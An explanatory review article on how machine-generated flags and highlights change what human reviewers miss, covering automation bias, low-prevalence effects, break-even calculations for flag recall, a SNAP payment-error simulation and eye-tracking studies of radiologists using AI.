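# How Machine-Generated Flags Affect What Human Reviewers Miss

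## What flags are and how their effect on reviewers is measured

A flag is a mark that software adds to material to show a reviewer where an error may be. Editors checking translations, programmers reviewing each other's code before it goes live, and radiologists studying scans now often work with material that software has already checked and flagged. Flags help reviewers catch the marked errors, but they may also make reviewers look less carefully at everything else. Researchers have been trying to measure how often that happens and how much harm it does.

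A reviewer might receive a 30-page report and have to decide whether to approve it, after a language model has already coloured six passages. Each coloured passage is a highlight, a flag that marks a span of text and leaves the reviewer to work out what might be wrong. If the model had added a sentence such as "this total does not match the table on page 12", the flag would be a critique, which describes the supposed problem in words.

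Suppose the report contains ten errors, and four of the six highlights mark real ones. The other two are false flags, which mark something that is not an error. Flag precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, here four out of six, or 67%. Flag recall is the share of real errors that are flagged, here four out of ten, or 40%, which leaves six errors unflagged.

Now give the plain report to one reviewer and the highlighted report to another of equal skill. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

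| | Plain report | Highlighted report |
|---|---|---|
| The four errors that the model highlights | 2 caught | 4 caught |
| The six errors with no highlight | 3 caught | 2 caught |
| All ten errors | 5 caught | 6 caught |

The middle row shows narrowing, which is a drop in a reviewer's attention or error detection outside the flagged places, compared with reviewing the same material without flags. The bottom row shows net detection, the share of all real errors, flagged or not, that the reviewer catches. In this example, the highlights cause narrowing but still raise net detection from 50% to 60%.

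Real checkers vary widely in precision and recall. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, reports that human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes its checker flagged, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also found 60.0% of 90 mistakes inserted for the test. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that flags important facts missing from AI-written medical summaries. It flagged 56.7% of the missing facts, but its precision was 17.7%, so more than four in five flags were false.

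Flagging software also misses some kinds of error more often than others, especially omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were deletions of information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in language models that check clinical notes. Given a flawed note and a corrected version, eight versions of the checker ranked the flawed one lower 79–94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing (ties count as half, and chance is 50%). A reviewer who trusts unflagged pages is therefore relying on the software to catch omissions, which it detects least well.

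### Omission errors, commission errors and automation bias

Highlights can lead the reviewer of the 30-page report into two mistakes. The reviewer may overlook an error on page 19 because nothing marked it, which is an omission error. Or the reviewer may accept a false flag and "correct" a passage that was right, which is a commission error. (An omission error is a reviewer's mistake. A fact that a document leaves out is a different thing, and "missing fact" is the term for it here.)

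False critiques encourage commission errors because they include reasons. A critique of a flaw that does not exist is called a hallucinated critique. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists graded AI-written reviews of research papers, and one expert found that the AI reviewer had misquoted the authors and then criticized them for the misquoted text.

Both mistakes are forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no flag. The idea comes from aviation research. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka described it in 1996 as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Trusting the absence of a flag may be the more dangerous mistake, since the bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal, according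 to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each list of medicines contained one dangerous choice. In some scenarios the software flagged the dangerous medicine, in others it was off, and in the rest it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one.

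With no alerts, the students missed 49.1% of the dangerous choices. They missed 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with the misplaced alerts. They also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of the cases where a false alert named it, compared with 7.4% of similar cases with no alerts. The researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them an on-screen drug reference to check against.

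Experience makes reviewers harder to mislead but does not fully protect them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were ratings of whole images, not flags in the sense used here, but they pulled readers towards the machine's answer in the same way.

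### What reviewers catch without help

Reviewers get aids because they miss many errors when working alone. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians were about equally bad at catching missing facts and wrong statements, so they do not seem to share the software's particular weakness at detecting missing facts.

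Detection rates are higher in other tasks, but still well short of 100%. The medical students in the prescribing experiment caught about half of the dangerous choices unaided. The clinicians who reviewed summaries for Bedi and colleagues found 50.4% of the missing facts without flags, even though they had the source document. Fox and colleagues also cite a test in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words, with individual detection rates from 42% to 92%.

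At these levels even a mediocre checker can add something, provided that the reviewer keeps looking elsewhere.

### What a study must show

Reviewers miss errors even without flags, so a missed error on page 19 doesn't show that the highlights on page 4 had any effect. To show narrowing, a study has to compare how often reviewers find the same unflagged errors when other parts of the material are flagged and when nothing is flagged. For the 30-page report, that means randomly assigning reviewers to the plain or the highlighted version and counting how many they find of the six errors that are not highlighted in either version. Each reviewer can read only one version, because they would remember the report the second time.

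Measuring the effect of flags also takes many reviewers or documents, because reviewers differ so much. The three clinicians in the medical summary study found 70%, 63% and 20% of the missing facts on their own. Bedi and colleagues handled this sensibly by giving each clinician some documents with flags and some without.

Looking only at reviewers who had flags can't show whether the flags made them miss other errors. These reviewers will nearly always catch more of the flagged errors than the unflagged ones, but that only shows that the flags work. The unflagged errors may be harder to find, which could also be why the software missed them.

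The medical summary study was careful but did not settle how flags affect what reviewers miss. In its headline result, coverage of missing facts rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with flags, but this measure counts a fact as found if either the clinician highlighted it or the software flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing about the flag. Coverage from the clinicians' own highlights rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, a gain that chance could explain (p = 0.08). When the researchers had a language model recheck the edited summaries, missing facts had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags.

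The flags left 43.3% of the missing facts unmarked, and the clinicians found 22.3% of all missing facts beyond the flags, or about half of the unmarked ones. Without any flags, they found 50.4% of all missing facts. The similarity of these rates doesn't show whether the flags made the clinicians search less widely, because the 50.4% covers both easy and hard facts, and the paper gives no unaided rate for the unflagged facts alone. Finding half of the unflagged facts would be a loss if clinicians without flags would have found 65% of them, and a gain if they would have found 35%. The study had only 75 reviews, and its three clinicians were co-authors, so it could not have settled whether there was a small effect in either direction.

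*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also lacks this comparison, but for a different reason. It tested whether a blatant error draws AI reviewers' attention away from other errors, using scientific papers with four planted errors each. The reviewers detected 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because no copy contained only one error.

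Vision researchers have long used a comparison that suits the study of flags. When a picture contains two targets, finding the first can make an observer less likely to report the second than if the second had appeared alone. Radiologists call this effect satisfaction of search. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of natural scenes. Some scenes held one conspicuous face, some one faint face, and some both. The effect is any drop in detection of the faint face when the conspicuous face is also present, compared with detection of the faint face alone. The design applies to flags better than the results do, because the observers find the first face themselves, whereas a machine supplies a flag.

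The prescribing experiment is closer to the case of flags. It randomly assigned alert types to scenarios, so across the 120 students the same dangerous choices appeared both with no alert system and with an alert on another medicine. Students missed 28.7 percentage points more of them when the alert was on another medicine. This result is limited as evidence of narrowing for two reasons. The alert on the other medicine was always false, so the result may not hold for flags that are correct but incomplete. Students also knew that no software was checking the scenarios without alerts, so the extra misses could come from the alert drawing their attention elsewhere or from a belief that the software had already cleared the rest of the list. Adding scenarios in which a checker was supposedly running but raised no alert would have helped to separate these explanations.

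### Weaker measures

Studies that cannot make this comparison use substitute measures, of which time spent is the easiest to record. Bedi and colleagues measured 11.4 minutes per review without flags and 11.3 with them, but the totals would also be similar if reviewers moved several minutes from the unflagged text to the flagged text. A shorter review may just mean that the flags saved work.

In code review, researchers can count the lines on which a reviewer comments. But a reviewer may read a line closely without commenting on it, and comments will cluster around flags whenever the flags mark real problems.

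Gaze coverage, the share of an image or page that an eye-tracker shows a reviewer looking at, is a better measure because it captures attention directly, and a fall in attention outside the flagged places is narrowing by definition. But it doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss as a result. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammography are explained by radiologists failing to search the right area, which leaves most misses in areas where the radiologist did look. Lyell and colleagues mention a similar effect with automated advice, where some people follow wrong advice even after viewing all the information that would refute it.

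The total number of errors found measures net detection, which is often what an employer cares about, but it can hide narrowing completely. In the invented example above, the total rises from five to six even though detection of the unflagged errors falls. The total can also drop without narrowing if false flags lead reviewers to dismiss real errors nearby.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Nearly every study that counts missed errors needs planted errors, because nobody knows how many errors a real report contains. *To Err Is Human* measured precision on genuine mistakes in real papers but had to insert 90 errors to measure recall.

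Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. The dangerous prescriptions in the Lyell experiment were deliberately unambiguous and severe. Litvak's papers contained ten errors each on average, and he states that how his errors compare with those in real papers "remains unknown". Deleting a fact convincingly is also hard because real clinical notes repeat themselves. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of their attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

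One difficulty with using natural errors is that someone has to decide what counts as one. In the medical summary study, a language model listed the important missing facts. When two clinicians labelled a sample of short visit notes by hand, their agreement on such facts scored only 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

For narrowing, reviewers with and without flags face the same planted errors, so an artificial mix of errors should distort the size of the effect more than its direction. The difficulty of the errors matters more, because if they are so obvious that everyone finds them or so subtle that nobody does, the two groups will score alike even when the flags have changed how people read.

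## Why a flag can lower scrutiny of the rest, and when that is a loss

A reviewer who misses an error on an unflagged page of a flagged report may have stopped looking too soon, expected the page to be clean, run short of time, or been looking for a different kind of mistake. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of misses, so experiments can in principle tell them apart. Whichever is right, giving less attention to unflagged text isn't always a loss, because that attention may do more good elsewhere.

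### Four ways a flag can cause misses elsewhere

A conspicuous flag can cause early quitting, which means that reviewers stop searching sooner than they would have without it. Finding a target quickly seems to have the same effect even without flags. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* controlled how long each find took by adding a target to the display after the observer had started searching. When targets appeared after two seconds, observers gave up on displays with no target 25% faster than in a control experiment. They also looked at fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. A flag that leads a reviewer to an error within seconds may likewise reduce how much they search before deciding they have looked enough.

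If a flag itself makes reviewers stop searching early, the extra misses should be on pages that carry a flag, even a false one, and in places the reviewer never looked. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) found early quitting in searches for a letter, but only when the marks were usually right.

Flags also change how often a reviewer should expect to find an error in the unflagged text. Suppose that 100 of a document's 1,000 paragraphs contain an error and that 80% of a checker's flags are correct. If the checker flags 40 of the errors, 6.3% of the unflagged paragraphs contain one, compared with 10% of all paragraphs. If it flags 80, 2.2% do. With a better checker, the reviewer is therefore searching for rarer errors.

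People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which vision researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other items did not reliably change, but people wanted much more evidence before reporting one.

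The effect may be smaller in the workplace than these experiments suggest. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when experimenters told observers after every trial whether they had been right, and few reviewers ever get that feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

The effect also may not carry over to flags. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) had 15 novices search simulated luggage X-rays for guns and knives. The novices missed 15% of the weapons when 6% of bags held one, 6% when half did, and 2% when 94% did. In a second experiment, 15 new observers saw a symbol before each bag that accurately indicated how likely a weapon was. When the symbol meant a 6% chance instead of 50%, observers gave up on empty bags sooner, but they did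 not miss reliably more weapons. Their expectations seemed to come mainly from several dozen earlier bags.

The absence of a flag is this kind of symbol. A reviewer who knows that the software found nothing on page 19 might read it faster without missing much more. Months of finding nothing on unflagged pages could increase misses more, unless reviewers respond to the error rate across everything they read, as the luggage searchers mostly did.

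If low expectations cause narrowing, the extra misses should build up as reviewers gain experience with a good checker, and they should also appear in documents with no flags. Some should be errors that the reviewer looked at and let pass. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) that people still missed rare targets on a continuously changing display, where there are no separate trials to quit. Giving up early therefore can't fully explain why people miss rare targets more often.

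The third mechanism is limited time, not a psychological effect. A reviewer with a deadline who spends minutes checking a flag has less time for the rest of the work. If this causes the extra misses, they should increase with the number of flags and the time each one takes to check, and they should disappear when the reviewer gets more time.

Finally, a flag may prime a reviewer to look for more of the same. Someone who has just confirmed two wrong citations may start checking citations and stop checking sums. Something similar happens in visual search when one kind of target is more common than another. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked both for specific objects and for anything belonging to a broad category. When the category targets were the rare ones, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific targets. Part of that gap arose because category targets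 were harder to find. When both kinds were equally common, observers missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also found that observers missed more of the rarer kind of target even when the total number of targets was unchanged.

These experiments varied how often each kind of target appeared over many trials, so they don't show that one flag is enough to prime anyone. Code review allows a more direct test, because researchers can flag one kind of bug and plant another. Priming should also make reviewers catch more of the unflagged errors that resemble the flagged ones, which the other mechanisms would not do. It would do the most harm where software consistently misses the same kind of error. A checker that flags wrong statements but seldom missing facts would keep steering its users away from missing facts.

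| Mechanism | Where the extra misses should fall | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Early quitting | Pages with a flag, in parts the reviewer never looked at | Showing flags only after a full pass |
| Lower expected error rate | All unflagged material, increasingly with experience | Regular encounters with unflagged errors |
| Time spent on flags | All unflagged material, in proportion to the checking | More time or fewer false flags |
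| Priming | Errors unlike the flagged ones | Flags of several kinds |

Psychologists who study automation have a broader explanation based on attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed two bodies of research that had developed separately, one on automation bias and the other on complacency, which is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. People who trust the system shift their attention to the other work, and because the system is usually right, nothing corrects the habit.

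Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on a similar process, in which people fail to take in information that contradicts the advice, even if they look at it. They report that automation bias and complacency affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

This account explains why a reviewer might look less at unflagged pages, but it doesn't show which of the four mechanisms are at work, and several could operate in the same reviewer. If it is right, narrowing will be worst when other work is waiting. But competing work can't be the only cause, since the letter searchers who quit early had just one task.

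### When flags raise the total

Narrowing lowers net detection only if it costs more errors than the flags add. Four quantities decide this:

- *q* is flag recall.
- *a* is the share of flagged errors that the reviewer catches.
- *b* is the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer catches when flags are shown.
- *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches with no flags at all.

Net detection with flags is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Flags pay when this exceeds *c*, which rearranges to

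*q* > (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

The top of the fraction is the loss on each unflagged error, and the bottom is how much more often the reviewer catches a flagged error than an unflagged one.

Suppose a report has 20 errors and a reviewer working without flags catches half of them (*c* = 0.50). With flags, the reviewer catches 85% of flagged errors and 30% of the rest. If the software flags 60% of the errors, the reviewer finds 10.2 of the 12 flagged errors and 2.4 of the other eight, for a total of 12.6, compared with 10 without flags. If the software flags only 30%, the reviewer finds 5.1 of six and 4.2 of 14, for a total of 9.3, which is fewer than without flags. The break-even point is reached when the software flags 0.20/0.55, or about 36%, of the errors. The checkers Litvak tested on psychology papers fell on both sides of that point, catching between 30% and 71% of the planted errors.

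The break-even point depends heavily on *b*. If the flags cause no narrowing, *b* equals *c*, the break-even point is zero, and any correct flag helps. If reviewers ignore unflagged text completely, *b* is zero and the software must flag at least 59% of the errors to break even.

The formula treats *b* as fixed, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that it will fall as recall rises and unflagged errors become rarer. This should have a limited effect on net detection, because fewer errors are then left for the reviewer to miss. With 80% recall, net detection would still be 70% if *b* fell to 0.10. The drop in *b* may still matter if the remaining errors are the serious ones.

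### Easy errors and hard errors

So far, a reviewer without flags has had the same chance of catching any error. In practice the errors that software flags may be easier or harder for people than the ones it misses. Let *c₁* be the unaided catch rate on the errors that the software flags, and *c₂* the unaided rate on the others. Flags pay when

*q*(*a* − *c₁*) > (1 − *q*)(*c₂* − *b*),

so that the gain on flagged errors exceeds the loss on unflagged ones.

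In the table, only the difficulty of the flagged errors changes. The reviewer still finds 10 of the same 20 errors unaided, and flags still raise the catch rate on flagged errors to 85%. Narrowing still makes the reviewer miss two-fifths of the unflagged errors they would otherwise have found, as in the fall from 50% to 30%.

| Unaided catch rate on the errors the software flags | Found with 60% recall | Found with 30% recall |
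|---|---|---|
| 70% (the software flags the easy ones) | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 50% (equal difficulty) | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| 30% (the software flags the hard ones) | 14.0 | 10.0 |

A checker is much more useful if it finds what people miss, which recall alone doesn't measure. The bottom row is probably too favourable, since a reviewer who would not have noticed an error unaided may also dismiss a correct highlight on it. Moher and colleagues suggest that automated marks may be wrong more often on the images that people also find difficult, in which case software and reviewer would tend to fail on the same images.

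Some errors are so hard to see that reading less carefully can't make a reviewer more likely to miss them. *Errors in visual search* separates two kinds of miss by showing people the same letter displays twice. If people miss 10% of targets each time by chance, they should miss the same target both times in 1% of displays. If the displays themselves cause the misses, they should miss it both times in 10%. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, say that every search task produces chance misses and that some also produce repeated ones, which they trace to the target. A reviewer who would miss an error on every reading loses nothing by reading that page less carefully, but a flag on the error may be the only way they will find it.

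### The cost of checking flags

Flag precision affects the break-even formula only through *b*, because every false flag uses time that the reviewer could have spent on unflagged text.

Suppose that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a page has a 1 − exp(−0.35*t*) chance of catching an error there, which means catching about 30% of the remaining errors each minute. With 60 minutes for 30 pages, the reviewer spends two minutes on each page and catches about 50% of errors. If eight false flags take three minutes each to dismiss, only 36 minutes remain, or 1.2 minutes a page, and the catch rate drops to about 34%. The reviewer is as careful as before and has no false sense of security, but misses more errors because there is less time for each page.

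Correct flags also take time to check. Suppose the software also flags 12 of the report's 20 errors, and each flag, true or false, takes three minutes to check. The 20 flags use up the whole hour, so the reviewer never reads the report. They find 10.2 errors, all of them flagged, barely more than the 10 they would have found by reading. At one minute per flag, 40 minutes remain for reading, and the total rises to about 13.2. Making flags quicker to check can therefore matter as much as making them more accurate.

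The curve is only a convenient assumption. It implies that reviewers would catch every error given enough time, but the repeated misses in visual search contradict this. Extra time does little to catch errors of that kind, so losing time adds few misses.

### When it makes sense to look less

Even a perfectly rational reviewer would often give unflagged text less time. Suppose half of the 20 errors are on the six flagged pages, so an average flagged page has four times as many errors as an unflagged one. To find the most errors in an hour, the reviewer should divide the time so that one more minute would find as many errors, on average, on any page. With the curve above, that means about 5.2 minutes on each flagged page and 1.2 minutes on each of the others.

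The catch rate on unflagged pages then falls from 50% to 34%, the same drop that the eight false flags caused. This time the reviewer benefits, because the catch rate on flagged pages rises to 84% and the total number of errors caught rises from 10 to 11.8. A study that measured only the unflagged pages would record substantial narrowing, even though the reviewer was using the hour as well as possible.

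However, the reviewer has to be right about how good the software is. If the flags were no better than random, the six flagged pages would contain about four of the 20 errors, and a reviewer who divided their time the same way would find only 8.9 errors in total. New users are unlikely to know how good a checker is, and they may not find out because nobody tells them about the errors they missed.

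The argument also assumes that time is short. A reviewer who skims the unflagged pages saves time but misses errors, and whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the errors do and what else the reviewer could do with the time. Moher and colleagues point out that it was partly rational for their letter searchers to stop sooner when the marks were reliable, because a target was then less likely to be elsewhere. They add that searching longer would have had little downside for those people except the extra time. When a reviewer is checking drug doses, a few more minutes are usually worthwhile.

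### Food-benefit reviews that check only the flags

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a case where time is very short. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate, which counts both underpayments and overpayments, is 6% or more. States can have experienced staff double-check cases before any money goes out, but they don't have the resources to check every part of every case.

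The simulation compares three ways of choosing what to check:

- With risk scores, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error. Staff then search set parts of each case, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and staff have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.
- With AI flags, staff check only the specific discrepancies that the software marks. Each flag takes five minutes, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they check.
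- In the combined method, staff check all the flags and then search the cases that have none. They never search a flagged case for anything else.

Chohlas-Wood assumes that the software flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the case file and that 80% of its flags are correct. The software can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

If staff check only the flags, *b* is zero. With the assumed rates, this would catch more errors than an ordinary search of everything only if the software flagged more than 62.5% (0.50/0.80) of all errors. The software flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace, so those would have to make up more than 78% of the total. This is why the results vary so much between states. In California, checking flags alone brings the error rate below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores need. In Massachusetts, staff run out of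 flags while the error rate is still above 6%.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%, flags alone bring 19 below that level, risk scores bring 25, and the combined method brings 26. At the median, risk scores alone take about seven times as much staff time as the combined method, or about four times as much if each flag takes 10 minutes to check.

The District of Columbia needs to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars, but the combined method eliminates only 55%, partly because staff don't search the rest of a flagged case. When Chohlas-Wood let staff search the unflagged parts as well, all 27 jurisdictions could get below 6%, but the cost rose in most of the others. For most states, then, it was better to keep the search narrow.

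With the combined method, it was also worse for staff to mishandle a flag than for the software to miss an error. The method succeeded in 25 jurisdictions when the software flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, but in 24 when staff corrected only 60% of the flagged ones. This is because staff may still search a case whose error the software missed, but they don't return to a case after dealing with its flags.

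These results come from assumed catch rates, and no reviewers took part. In the combined method, staff have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in each part of the unflagged cases they search, however many flags they have already checked. If months of reliable flags led them to expect few errors in unflagged cases, that rate would be lower. Chohlas-Wood tested rates of 80% and 90%, but none below 50%.

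## Visual search experiments and radiologists' eye movements

Chohlas-Wood had to assume how often staff find errors outside the flags. That rate is easier to measure in a laboratory, because researchers know where every target is and can show people the same picture with and without a mark. Vision researchers have done this with letters and found that people can miss far more targets when a mark is in the wrong place. A few teams have recorded radiologists' eye movements as they read scans with and without software marks. Radiologists looked at less of the image with the software's help in one study, but at more in another.

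### A red circle around one letter

An experiment by Moher and colleagues comes closest to the comparison needed to test for narrowing. The 163 participants, most of them recruited online, looked for a tilted T among tilted Ls on a cloudy background that imitated breast tissue. Each display held 12 letters, and a third of the displays contained a T. Participants had up to 20 seconds to press one key if they thought there was a T and another if they thought there wasn't.

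The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every display that contained a T and in half of the displays that didn't. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one of these groups and 25% of the time for the other. Participants knew that the circle would sometimes mark the target, but not how often. After 50 practice displays, they got no feedback on their answers. All three groups saw the same letters in the same positions.

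| Group | Ts found when the circle was on the T | Ts found when the circle was on an L | All Ts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | – | – | 63% |
| Circle on 75% of Ts | 89% | 42% | 78% |
| Circle on 25% of Ts | 84% | 62% | 67% |

When the 75% circle was on an L, people found the T elsewhere on the display 42% of the time, compared with 63% when there were no circles. They missed a third of the Ts that they would otherwise have found. The 25% circle caused no such loss.

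The better circle also appeared on half of the displays without a T, so it marked a T only 37.5% of the time, which is its flag precision. The 25% circle had a precision of 12.5%. Because the circles differed in both recall and precision, the experiment can't show which difference made people search less.

Applying the break-even formula to these results, with *a* = 0.89, *b* = 0.42 and *c* = 0.63, shows that the circles have to mark at least 0.21/0.47, or about 45%, of the Ts to be worth having. They marked 75%, and people who had them found 15 percentage points more of the Ts than people who didn't.

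Circling 25% of Ts did no harm, although the same calculation, taken literally, implies that it should have, because 25% is well below 45%. People with those circles found 67% of Ts, compared with 63% without circles, a difference that chance could explain. They had kept searching the other letters, so *b* stayed at 0.62 and their break-even point was only about 5%. People's habits change with the reliability of the flags, so a value of *b* measured with one checker may be badly wrong for another.

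When flags get worse, reviewers may miss more until they change how they search. If people used to a circle that marked 75% of Ts were switched to one that marked 25%, and kept searching as before, they would find about 54% of the Ts, fewer than with no circles. The same could happen to users of a checker that works well on one kind of document and badly on another. Moher and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how quickly people adapt.

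### How long people searched before giving up

On displays with no T, response times show how soon people stopped looking. People without circles and people with the 25% circle both took about 4.4 seconds to answer that there was no T. People with the 75% circle took 3.3 seconds when the display had a circle and 3.5 seconds when it didn't.

The gap between 3.3 and 3.5 seconds reflects early quitting in response to the circle itself. But most of the time saved did not depend on whether a circle was present. Working with a good circle had made people give up sooner on every display, which is closer to the effect of a lower expected error rate. Both mechanisms seem to have contributed.

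Their expectations were fairly accurate, even though they had received no feedback. Once someone had checked the circle and found an L, the chance that there was a T somewhere else was 20% with the 75% circle and 43% with the 25% circle. When asked afterwards, the two groups guessed 23% and 37% on average. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all displays with a circle, including the ones where the circle was on the T.)

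This experiment doesn't show how often people would miss a T on a display with no mark, because in both groups with circles, every display with a T also had a circle. That case matters a great deal for documents. People's guesses suggest that the absence of a circle reassured them more when the circle was better. People with the 75% circle thought that 18% of the displays without a circle contained a T, and people with the 25% circle thought 27% did. The true figure was zero in both groups.

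No display contained two Ts, so every T that people missed because of a circle was on a display where the circle was a false flag. A reviewer who confirms a correct flag and then overlooks a second error is in a different situation, closer to satisfaction of search.

### When targets are rare

A T appeared on a third of Moher's displays, far more often than cancers appear in screening. Most earlier work used even higher rates. In a 2012 experiment that Moher and colleagues describe, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe also circled letters in red and tracked people's eyes. Observers were more likely to miss a target when something else was marked, and they looked at less of the display when marks were present.

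Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, then tested whether the harm from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks scans, increases when targets are rare. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes the experiment in *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*. Thirty students searched 384 images for lines that crossed to form a perfect T, which appeared in half of the images in some blocks and only 10% in others. The students were much less likely to find a target that the software had failed to mark, and this effect was larger in the blocks where targets were rare.

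The researchers proposed that people who expect the software to mark most targets require more evidence before reporting anything unmarked. A second experiment, with 31 new participants, supports this explanation. The software's assessment appeared only after a person had selected a spot, and the loss on unmarked targets disappeared.

Even 10% is high compared with real screening. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, who puts the share of women with cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%. If the harm keeps growing as targets become rarer, laboratory experiments understate it. But nobody has run this kind of experiment at 0.4%, because people would have to read thousands of images to come across a handful of targets.

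### What radiologists look at

Experiments in which students look for letters may be a poor guide to how radiologists search images after decades of practice. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience in breast screening. Each radiologist read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with AI software. The software showed each woman's risk category as soon as the images opened, but marked suspicious areas only when the radiologist clicked a button.

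The researchers measured gaze coverage by drawing a circle around each point where the eyes rested and calculating how much of the breast the circles covered. Each circle had a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle, a standard estimate of how much a person can usefully see without moving their eyes.

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast area looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
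| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Cancers recalled (sensitivity) | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |

With AI, the area under the curve improved for nearly every radiologist. This measure is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The changes in sensitivity (p = 0.06), specificity and reading time were not statistically significant. Coverage, meaning how much of the breast a radiologist looked at, fell significantly (p = 0.004) and was lower with AI for 10 of the 12 radiologists.

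Although their attention narrowed, the radiologists missed fewer cancers with AI, in 115 of 900 readings compared with 165 without it. Gommers (2026) sorts the misses by the radiologist's eye movements in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the full study. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Cancers missed | Unaided | With AI |
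|---|---|---|
| The radiologist never looked at the cancer | 21 | 10 |
| Looked at it for a second or less | 50 | 24 |
| Looked longer and still did not recall the woman | 94 | 81 |

Only about one in eight of the cancers that radiologists missed unaided was in a place they had never looked. In most cases they had looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it. With machine assistance they looked at a little less of the breast, which could increase only the misses in places they never looked. Those misses decreased too, though none of the changes in the mix of errors was statistically reliable. The radiologists seem to have stopped looking at places where there was little to find. Gommers points out that experienced radiologists also tend to cover less of an image than beginners do, and perform better.

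Coverage still limits what people can find. An article in Diagnostic Imaging reports that radiologists searching lung CT scans had a less than 1% chance of detecting a nodule if their gaze never came within 50 pixels of it. When it did, they recognised between 47% and 83% of the nodules, depending on the radiologist. A CT scan is a stack of many images that the radiologist scrolls through, so it's much easier to pass over part of it than part of a mammogram. How much a drop in coverage matters therefore depends on the material.

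The main weakness of the Dutch experiment, as evidence about narrowing, is that the software was too accurate. On its own it had an area under the curve of 0.99, better than the radiologists using it, and it put no cancers in its lowest risk category, so the radiologists had none to miss there. They spent less time on the women in that category (20.1 seconds instead of 25.1) and more on those rated medium-high (47.2 instead of 36.7). Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that the low scores probably reassured them.

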